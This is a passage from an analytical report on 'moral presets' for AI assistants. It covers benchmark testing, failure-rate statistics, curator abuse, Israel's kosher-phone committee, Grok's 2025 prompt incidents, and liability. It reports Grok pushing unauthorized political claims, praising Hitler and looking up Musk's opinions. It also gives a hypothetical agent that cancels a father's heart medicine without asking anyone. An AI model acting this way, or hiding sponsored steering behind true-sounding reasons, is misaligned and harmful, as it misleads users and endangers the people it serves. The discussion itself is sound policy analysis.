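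Human grading avoids some of the problems with model judges, but it is slow. The Gospel Coalition lists the small number of questions and the limits of hand-grading among its test's main weaknesses. The seven questions are also about doctrine, so a model could answer them all perfectly and still give a Christian bad advice about her marriage. Slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) were still using the 2025 test in June 2026. According to the slides, the team had expected little difference between the services.

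Graham suspects that developers' decisions caused the differences, partly because several models opened most of their answers to a question with the same sentence. Developers' training surely affects such answers, but a repeated opening doesn't show that anyone wrote it deliberately. Training a model to be cautious may be enough to make it repeat a safe phrase.

The Gospel Coalition says that Graham tested only bare questions because every service could score 100 if the user told it which creed to follow. If that is even roughly right, the low scores in both benchmarks reflect models' default behavior rather than their abilities, and a short preset would remove most of the problem, along with most of Gloo's advantage.

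### Whether instructions change moral answers

Several studies have tested whether written values change a model's answers, though none used the Gospel Coalition's creeds. In *Encoding Values*, Balaji, Nema and colleagues (2025) wrote seven constitutions, matched in length, with ten principles each. Five expressed a moral outlook: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, Indigenous sovereignty, universal human rights, and ubuntu, an African philosophy of community. The other two were a neutral constitution and a placebo made of random adjectives. The researchers asked four models 100 questions under each constitution, for a total of 2,800 answers.

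The moral constitutions brought answers closer to the outlook they described and raised the answers' judged quality, without making them more toxic. The effect was strongest on morally charged tasks. The placebo didn't produce these improvements, so the content of the constitutions evidently mattered. This control is valuable because any long list of instructions might change a model's answers somewhat.

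The measures favour vocabulary, however. One counted words typical of each outlook, and another measured how similar an answer's meaning was to that of the constitution's source texts. A model could score well on both by adding words like "community" and "ancestors" to its usual answers without changing its advice. For the fourth measure, a model judge rated answers for authenticity, helpfulness and safety. The study collected only one answer for each combination, so it couldn't show whether a model would answer the same way twice.

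*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral verdicts with people's, using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and 51,776 judgments from other users. For each dilemma, it measured the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The best unsteered method, which pooled several models' answers, was off by 22 percentage points on average. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it was off by about 31 points, and the models often gave the same answer repeatedly, usually "acceptable".

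To steer the models, Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's explanations into 60 kinds and counted how often each kind came up for each topic. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and asked the model to judge by the resulting profile. The average error fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas from 31 to 5. When they instead used the six broad categories of a well-known psychological theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, the results didn't improve. This suggests that a curator should name specific values and not just write "be fair and loyal".

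An error of 8 points is impressive, but it measures only how closely the model matches a group's overall split. Suppose 50 people who prize loyalty condemn a man for skipping his brother's wedding, and 50 who prize independence excuse him. A model that excused him when given the loyalty profile and condemned him when given the independence profile would get every profile wrong, yet its error would be zero because it would still match the 50–50 split. Curators need to know whether the model gives the right verdict for their own values in each case, which this error doesn't measure.

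Other results show more errors. *VALUEFLOW* used value profiles to predict how people would answer survey questions. On questions about religion, steering raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from 44.5 to 57.4 percent. That was among the study's larger improvements, but the model still got about 43 percent of the answers wrong. Newer models would presumably do better, though survey answers are hard to predict from a person's values alone.

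The wording of the values matters as well as their content. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave coding agents either a statement of values centred on openness or the same commitments rewritten as rules, outcomes to aim for, or virtues. Agents with any of the three rewrites scored higher on new tasks than agents given no values, but the rules and outcomes versions scored about 2 percent lower than the original, a statistically significant difference. Every rewrite was longer than the original, which may partly explain the drop. The scores measure how well the agents worked rather than how faithfully they followed the values, but a curator who rewrites virtues as rules should still test the new version.

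### What a passing score can hide

A model judge may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. If both learned from similar text that telling relatives a comforting lie is kind, the judge will pass an answer that violates a preset that is strict about honesty. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models tend to score their own writing above writing by others that people consider equally good. Gloo's Christian benchmark used OpenAI's models as judges in June, and OpenAI's models had the smallest falls in score. That could easily be a coincidence, because in December their falls were ordinary and Qwen3 scored highest.

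Model judges also disagree about whether a text supports or opposes a value. When *VALUEFLOW* had several models rate how strongly a text expressed a value, from −10 to 10, the ratings had opposite signs 48 percent of the time. Rewording the instructions moved a rating by 3.6 points on average. Having the models rank texts against one another cut the conflicting signs to 29 percent and agreed better with human labels. A tester who has to use a model judge should therefore ask which of two answers fits the preset better, instead of asking for a score out of 100.

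Benchmarks have few questions on the topics where presets matter most. Gloo's benchmark has about 460 open-ended questions, roughly 66 per dimension, and deliberately leaves out disputes between denominations and polarising moral issues. This makes it fairer to different churches, but a user may want a preset because her church has a position on one of those issues. Random samples can also miss rare cases. If 1 in 200 of a user's questions is about a dying relative, a random sample of 300 has a 22 percent chance of including none (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22).

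Tests that ask single questions miss failures that develop over a conversation. Suppose the man whose mother had a bad scan asks his preset whether to tell her, and it gives the answer the ethicist would. He replies that she has always hated hospitals, then that his sister agrees and he only needs help wording a text message. By the fifth message, the model may be drafting the lie that the preset forbids. Neither Gloo's benchmark nor the Gospel Coalition's would catch this.

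Test results also go out of date as models are replaced. By Gloo's count, only 5 of the 20 models it tested in December were still available to test in June. If a curator publishes a careful evaluation in the spring, most users may be running a different model by the autumn.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose a preset fails on a fraction p of the questions its users ask, and a tester draws n of those questions at random. The chance that it passes all of them is

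(1 − p)ⁿ

If a preset fails 1 percent of the time, its chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row is just under 5 percent. A tester who sees about 300 straight passes can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 percent. At that rate, someone who asks 20 moral questions a week would still get about ten failures a year.

| Highest failure rate not excluded | Straight passes needed | Failures a year at 20 questions a week |
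|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 52 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |

Whether ten failures a year are tolerable depends on what the failures are about. A vegan might not mind ten wrong answers about which wines contain fish products, but one wrong answer about her mother could be too many. If a curator has 10,000 such users, a 1 percent failure rate means about 104,000 bad answers a year.

The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the users' questions. Three hundred versions of the same ten dilemmas are closer to ten tests than to three hundred. It also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If a model judge detects only half of them, 300 straight passes rule out only failure rates above 2 percent.

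Good presets will often fail such a test. A preset that goes wrong on 1 question in 500 has a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 questions. The curator will then be tempted to revise the text until it passes the same 300 questions, which fits the text to those questions. A larger test, planned to allow for one mistake, is better. One failure in 473 questions supports the same conclusion as none in 299, provided the tester chose the number of questions beforehand.

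### A test that a curator could run

Suppose a vegan society wants to test a preset it has written. It should first publish the text, its version number, the exact model and settings it will test, and what counts as a failure. Ordering honey when the text forbids it is clearly a failure, but ordering a wine whose maker doesn't list its ingredients may not be.

The society would then need cases that nobody involved in writing the preset has seen. It could ask eight vegans who disagree with one another to write 60 each, including some who reject the preset's exception for secondhand leather, because the curator's friends tend to write cases that the text handles well and rivals know where it is vague. Of the 480 cases, 400 might follow the mix of questions that users actually ask, and 80 might cover rare and serious ones, such as a child's medicine that comes only in a gelatine capsule. The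 society would need to score the two groups separately, since good results on the 400 could hide failures on the 80. Some cases should be conversations in which the user argues back several times.

The curator should write down a verdict on each case before seeing any of the model's answers. A second person should then try to work out those verdicts from the published text alone. Where the two disagree, the text is unclear, and the society should clarify it before blaming the model.

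The model should answer every case once with the preset, once without it, and once with a placebo of the same length, as in Balaji and colleagues' study. If it agrees with the curator on 93 percent of cases with the preset and 91 percent without, the preset has very little effect, even though 93 percent is high agreement.

People should grade the answers without knowing which of the three versions produced them. At three minutes each, one person would need 72 hours to read all 1,440 answers, which is a lot for volunteers but reasonable for a society whose preset thousands of people use. To save time, a model could grade the answers from the two comparison versions, with people checking a sample. People would still read all 480 answers from the real preset, which would take 24 hours. At least one grader should be a vegan who dislikes the society's position, because she would have a strong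 motive to notice when an answer departs from it.

The society should publish the individual failures along with the total. If users can see that the preset went wrong on 6 of the 80 serious cases, and that 5 of those 6 involved medicine, they know to take questions about medicine to a pharmacist instead.

After that, the assistant should keep using the tested version of the model as long as its supplier offers it. When the supplier withdraws it, or the society changes the text, the assistant should tell users that the new combination is untested until the society has run the cases again. Each new round should include some fresh cases, because developers may have trained on the published ones, and some old cases, so the society can see which answers have changed.

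## How curators can abuse trust and what limits them

A preset that passes every test can still harm its users months later, because the curator keeps control of it. Most curators will probably never misuse that control, but there are several ways to do so, and users will struggle to notice most of them.

### How a curator could misuse a preset

A curator can earn trust with one text and then replace it with another. One motive is money, since a preset with 50,000 users is valuable to anyone who wants to influence them. Something similar has happened with browser extensions, which also update themselves. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it to a buyer he didn't name. Google disabled the extension in February 2021 because it contained malware. A few programmers had found suspicious code months earlier, but to everyone else the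 extension looked the same as before. A cryptographic signature on a preset wouldn't prevent this, because the curator can sell the signing key along with the preset.

A curator can profit from paid content even if each user loses little. Suppose a vegan preset has 100,000 users who each buy two cartons of oat milk a week, and a brand offers the curator 5 cents a carton. The curator earns $520,000 a year. If the brand costs 20 cents more a carton than its rivals, each user loses about $21 a year, which few would notice. The assistant can give a true reason for its choice, such as the brand's good record on animal welfare, and leave out the payment.

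A curator can easily disguise political content as a value. The same file could contain "respect people who protect animals", which is a value, and "prefer the candidates that animal groups endorse", which is campaigning. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this is a general weakness of writing values as plain text, because nothing in the format distinguishes a value from a slogan or a passing fad. (This is Joe Edelman, not the Edelman who studied TRUSTe.) They would replace plain text with structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value. They concede that this is still mostly theoretical. A determined curator could presumably still fit a slogan into the structure.

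They also describe how incentives distort values without anyone intending it. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures this as "daily active users" and its owners measure it as quarterly revenue. A curator paid per conversation could, without meaning to, revise a preset about family life until it mostly keeps people talking to their assistant.

A curator can also extend her authority from one subject to others. An expert on animal ethics whose preset starts advising people about vaccines is using trust she earned on another subject. She gains influence and, if she takes sponsors, has more to sell them. Users may not notice because the assistant sounds equally confident about everything and each step seems reasonable. The preset might first cover food, then the gelatine in capsules, then which medicines are worth taking.

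A curator can abuse trust by leaving out respected people in the same tradition who disagree. If a rabbi writes "Jewish law forbids this" when a third of his colleagues permit it, users may obey him more readily than if he had called it his opinion. They see a source for the ruling and have no reason to look for the sources he omitted.

A curator whose users can't easily leave has less need to satisfy them. A user might have two years of stored rulings that work with only one preset, or belong to a family that shares its settings. She probably won't find out how hard it is to leave until she tries.

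### Phones that rabbis approve

Israel's "kosher phones" are perhaps the closest thing yet to a moral preset for a whole community. Most users are haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Religion News Service described in 2022 how rabbis organised the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which worked with Israel's three major mobile companies to create a phone without messaging, video or internet. The phones have their own range of numbers, so anyone who gets a call can tell whether the caller's phone is supervised, as The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* explains.

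The committee also controls which numbers the phones can reach. According to The Jerusalem Post, the mobile company Rami Levy Communications said that the committee blocks numbers at its discretion under agreements that subscribers sign, and that the company neither initiates nor benefits from the blocks. Cellular Israel, which sells phone plans, tells customers on a help page to contact the committee if they want a number opened.

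The committee blocked phone sex services, but it also blocked government welfare agencies and support centres for victims of sexual and domestic violence. Religion News Service reported that the rabbis preferred to handle such violence within the community. This gives the committee's members a conflict of interest, since a caller may want to report someone community leaders know and respect. The Forward's *Kosher Phones Block Rape Crisis Hotline* quotes an angry user who wondered whether the national ambulance service would be next. LGBTQ organisations and the Israeli Reform Movement petitioned against the blocking of LGBTQ hotlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli LGBTQ organizations file petition against kosher phone industry*.

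Yoaz Hendel, then communications minister, tried to limit the committee's power. The Jerusalem Post's *Kosher cellphone service faces day of reckoning* reports that he banned the committee from blocking welfare services and state institutions. He also made phone companies record the reason for each block and publish lists of blocked numbers. In 2022 he decided that adults could keep their numbers when they switched to a smartphone. He wanted rival rabbinical committees to form, so that people could choose between standards.

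The committee petitioned the Supreme Court, and Israel National News reported a prayer gathering at the Western Wall against the reform. The court issued an interim order that delayed the reform by several months. The government was already about to leave office, and JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim* described the delay as "effectively killing" the reform.

The next parliament moved in the opposite direction. Under a law passed in July 2024, people who switch from a kosher phone to an unapproved one can't keep their number. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 600,000 people use kosher phones. Changing numbers is a nuisance, and it also lets users' relatives and employers know that they have left the system. Leaving can affect their children too, because a school place may depend on the parents having a kosher phone.

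The new rules also had to specify which helplines the committee may not block. An early draft protected lines that were open at least eight hours a day and received at least 100,000 shekels a year from the state. According to Welfare Ministry figures in Protocol 552 of the Knesset's Economic Affairs Committee (2024), 26 lines met this neutral-sounding test and 4 were open too few hours. Three of those four served LGBT callers and the other served victims of prostitution.

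Protocol 572 of the same committee (2025) shows how the members settled the matter that January. They protected any line with a human answering and a health professional or social worker in charge, if it also met one of three conditions:

- 100,000 shekels of state support a year and six hours of service a day
- 250,000 shekels of state support a year
- service around the clock, five days a week, which a lawyer or accountant confirms every year

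Gilad Kariv, an opposition member, had objected that a government shouldn't decide through its grants which helplines people can reach. The third condition partly meets his objection, because it requires no grant. But the chairman chose six hours while noting that the Welfare Ministry's contracts paid for four, so a small line that opens only for the hours the ministry funds would still be unprotected.

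In 2026, Army Radio reported that kosher phones couldn't reach a suicide-prevention hotline, a child welfare council and many other services. It isn't clear whether these lines met the conditions, or whether anyone was enforcing them. Arutz Sheva (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Knesset passed a law requiring public bodies to send voice messages to kosher phone users, who could otherwise miss deadlines and lose rights. The law helps these users but doesn't change the committee's power.

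### Why many users defend the committee

In *Haredi Society and the Internet* (INSS, February 2022), Shlomo Black argues that most haredim accept the restrictions. In a 2020 government survey, 61 percent used the internet, but 70 percent had no phone with internet access and 85 percent avoided social networks. In 2014, two leading rabbis permitted filtered mobile internet for earning a living, and the share of haredim using mobile internet then rose from 15 to 30 percent. Black counts this as evidence that the rabbis' approach works, though smartphones were spreading everywhere in those years. He thinks the committee should be more transparent, but expects outside pressure to make the community more rigid.

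*What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?*, an essay in the haredi journal Tzarich Iyun, defends kosher phone numbers more as the mark of a communal sphere than as protection from bad content. Ordinary users seem to see the numbers similarly. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics* (2025) examined 1,905 posts from an ultra-Orthodox forum and found that people saw phone numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power. Others value the simpler life. One member of the community told the Daily Herald that she uses a smartphone but wishes she didn't have to, because technology takes up everyone's time and attention.

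These are good reasons for having the phones but much weaker reasons for letting the same committee block a suicide hotline. The signed agreements don't settle whether the committee should have that power, because subscribers can't know which numbers it will block next year, and a teenager who borrows the family phone hasn't signed an agreement.

It is also hard to tell how many users agree with the committee. In August 2026 Isaac Amit, the president of the Supreme Court, remarked that many kosher phone users also carry an ordinary smartphone. Israel National News' *‘Brazen mockery’: Justice Amit’s ‘two phones’ remark sparks haredi uproar* (2026) reports that the haredi party Shas accused him of mocking the public. If Amit is right, some people keep the approved phone for their children's school and use the other in private, so the number of subscribers overstates the committee's support.

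### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. Its users get the developer's default values rather than a preset they picked, but the events of 2025 show what can happen when a few people control a prompt that millions rely on.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed it.

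On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 that morning and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, which made some observers suspicious, but no public evidence shows he ordered the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the answers around the clock.

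In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. But xAI mainly blamed an update to other code, active for 16 hours, that restored old instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not fear offending people. By xAI's account, anyone who read only the published prompt would have missed the main cause.

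That month users also noticed that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, apparently without being told to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. A preset could go wrong in the same way if a model that can identify the ethicist it is following starts looking up her views on tax.

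All of these explanations come from xAI, and no outsider has confirmed who did what. People noticed the May change only because it was clumsy. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have lasted for months.

### Presets chosen for other people

So far, the person who trusts the curator has also been the person who uses the preset. But parents, schools, employers and congregations will often choose presets for other people, who may never have heard of the curator.

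Parents have the best claim to choose a preset for someone else, because young children need someone to choose for them. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off choices their children will want to make as adults. A preset that keeps an AI from discussing dating with a nine-year-old closes off very little, but one that has it tell a sixteen-year-old that no decent person leaves the faith may close off a great deal. Children should have more say as they get older, and should always know that a preset is running and who wrote it.

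Schools have some reason to be more cautious with AI than with other software. Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide for Jewish educators, argues that adults who use AI at the office misjudge its risk to children, who use chatbots far more and come to rely on them. It links to a list of phones with AI blocked, which two separate bodies supervise. But a school can choose badly. The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* (2026) reports that approved phones given to students at a Jerusalem yeshiva had a loophole that let the students install almost any app. Students who never wanted the restrictions have good reason to look for loopholes, whereas a vegan who picked her own preset would be more likely to report one.

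An employer can reasonably decide how an assistant behaves at work. A Catholic hospital may want its assistant to follow Catholic rules when drafting hospital policy, but the hospital shouldn't apply those rules when a nurse asks the assistant about her own pregnancy. Congregations rarely have the power to impose a preset, but they can require one for things members need, as some schools do with kosher phones. If a member accepts a preset to get her son into school, her consent is weak because refusing could keep him out.

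The most serious danger is that the person who chose the preset may be the one causing harm. A father who hits his son could install a preset that treats all complaints about parents as disrespect. If the son asks, the assistant should still tell him that hitting him is wrong and whom to call, and it shouldn't tell the father that his son asked.

### Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

Suppose a woman's AI assistant follows a vegan preset at its strictest level and also orders her father's medicine. Because his heart medicine comes in gelatine capsules, the assistant cancels the order. It finds no vegan version and mentions this in a weekly summary. She doesn't read the summary, and four days later her father is in hospital.

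The curator should have included an exception for medicine. The omission is hard to excuse because the Vegan Society's definition of veganism requires people to avoid animal products only "as far as is possible and practicable". The developer let a preset cancel a prescription without asking anybody. The daughter chose the strictest setting and ignored the summary, and her father made none of these choices.

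The developer, the curator and the daughter can each blame the other two, but that shouldn't reduce anyone's blame, since any one of them could have prevented the harm. The developer probably deserves the most blame, because one rule about medicine would have protected every user of every preset. If the curator had warned that nobody had tested the preset on medicine, the daughter would deserve more of the blame.

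Courts have treated advice differently depending on whether it looks like a book or a tool. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two people who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Courts had held a maker of aeronautical charts liable for errors, but the judges said a chart was like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use one. A preset is like the encyclopedia when a person reads it, but seems closer to the chart when an agent acts on it. A revised European directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product but not the content of digital files, and a preset has features of both.

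Companies can't avoid liability by blaming the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### What lawyers and trustees owe

The law has long regulated people who exercise power on behalf of someone who can't easily check them. Trustees and lawyers owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to use their position for their own benefit, and a duty of care, which requires competent work.

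The trustee's duty of loyalty is very strict. In a 1726 English case, a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child, so the trustee managing the lease renewed it for himself. The court made him hand it over to the child anyway, because it feared what trustees would do if it allowed exceptions. That reasoning suits curators. If a curator takes payment to favor a brand of oat milk, a user can't tell whether it was really the best choice, so banning such payments would protect her better than arguing about each one.

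American lawyers may act despite some conflicts of interest if the client gives informed consent in writing. A client can dismiss her lawyer at any time, and the lawyer must then give her the papers she is entitled to. A curator could similarly let departing users take their stored rulings with them.

The duty of care is harder to apply to curators because a curator, unlike a lawyer, doesn't know the circumstances of the people she serves. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a man who published investment newsletters didn't have to register as an investment adviser, because he gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A curator is in a similar position, so it would be unfair to expect her to know each user's circumstances. But she can test the preset, warn users about its gaps and correct mistakes quickly.

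A bishop who writes a preset may owe his first loyalty to the Church rather than to users, much as the trustees of a charity serve its purpose and not any particular person. This is acceptable if he says so, because users can then expect advice that favours Church teaching over their own wishes.

### What each safeguard stops and what it costs

A public change log is the most direct remedy for silent changes. It should show the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the person responsible. Most users will never read it, so it works only if a few critics do. It also has to cover everything that affects the answers, as the July failure at xAI showed. Logs take honest curators little effort, but a full list of what a preset blocks can help a teenager get around the preset.

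If users must also consent to updates, a buyer can't change 100,000 users' presets overnight. But if each user spends two minutes a month on an update, they will spend a total of 40,000 hours a year, and most will soon click "accept" without reading. Urgent corrections would also arrive late. One compromise is to run a fixed set of test cases, chosen by someone other than the curator, before each update and ask for consent only if an answer changes.

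Having someone other than the author certify a preset makes it harder for a curator to include paid content or hide dissent, provided the curator can't choose a lenient certifier. Separate certification takes money and time, and a small tradition may not have enough qualified people to fill both roles.

Expiry dates help limit gradual abuses. A user who has to renew her food preset every year has a chance to notice that it now covers medicine. But presets may lapse at bad times. A Sabbath preset that expired on a Friday night would stop working when its user couldn't renew it, so it should keep running for a few weeks after the first reminder.

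Second opinions from within the tradition are the best remedy for hidden dissent, because a user can accept them without leaving her faith. An assistant could show a second recognised authority's view whenever it differs from the curator's. Users may then pick whichever answer is easier, though the second authority may not be more lenient. When Rabbi Edelstein set up an alternative to the kosher phone committee, his supporters complained that the committee didn't serve all communities, according to ch10.co.il's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body*. They still planned to keep phones kosher after Hendel's reform, but under different management.

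A universal floor limits the damage any abuse can do. It would have kept the father supplied with his pills and the suicide hotline open. But whoever writes the floor has power over every community. The draft helpline rules show how a condition about opening hours can exclude particular groups.

When users can easily leave, curators have a reason to avoid any kind of abuse that users might discover, but this does little to prevent abuse that goes unnoticed. It also makes long-term work harder to fund, because curators can't count on subscribers staying another year.

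### Whether floors and exit rights are liberal impositions

Many communities would object that the last two safeguards aren't neutral. Liberals think of a preset as something an individual can choose and drop. For a haredi family, the phone is part of a shared way of life, and one person's freedom to leave unnoticed changes it for everyone. If people can keep a kosher number on a smartphone, others can no longer infer from the number that its owner uses a kosher phone. Hendel's assurance that those who wanted kosher phones could keep them didn't address this objection.

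Floors and exit rights do express values, as the objection says, but the communities' own defence depends on one of those values. The phone company justifies the blocks by citing agreements that subscribers signed, and the Knesset's *Communications Bill (Amendment No. 76)* (2022) described such limits as "agreed restrictions". Agreement is poor evidence of what people want if they can't withdraw it. The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who would let groups live by very illiberal rules, still insists that members must be free to leave.

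The formal freedom to leave may not be enough. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Hutterites expelled from their colony for joining another church had no claim to a share of its property. They had spent their working lives there and left with almost nothing. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that leaving is often hardest for the women and girls who most need to, because they may have little education and know nobody outside the group.

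Other people are entitled to impose some penalties for leaving a curator, but the curator builds in others. Friends may disapprove of someone who gives up a kosher phone, and no software should try to prevent that. Losing the phone number is a built-in penalty, and it is avoidable. A phone company could instead show an approval mark beside the caller's number and remove it when the caller switches phones. This would let people keep their numbers while still showing the community who uses an approved phone.

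A floor is easier to defend when the tradition already accepts its contents. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment, including the Sabbath, so a rabbi already has reason to keep a suicide hotline open. That argument won't persuade him about a general LGBT helpline, which he may see as encouraging sin. Defenders of the floor can reply that some of the helpline's callers are suicidal teenagers who wouldn't dare to phone anyone else, but he may still prefer a helpline his community runs.
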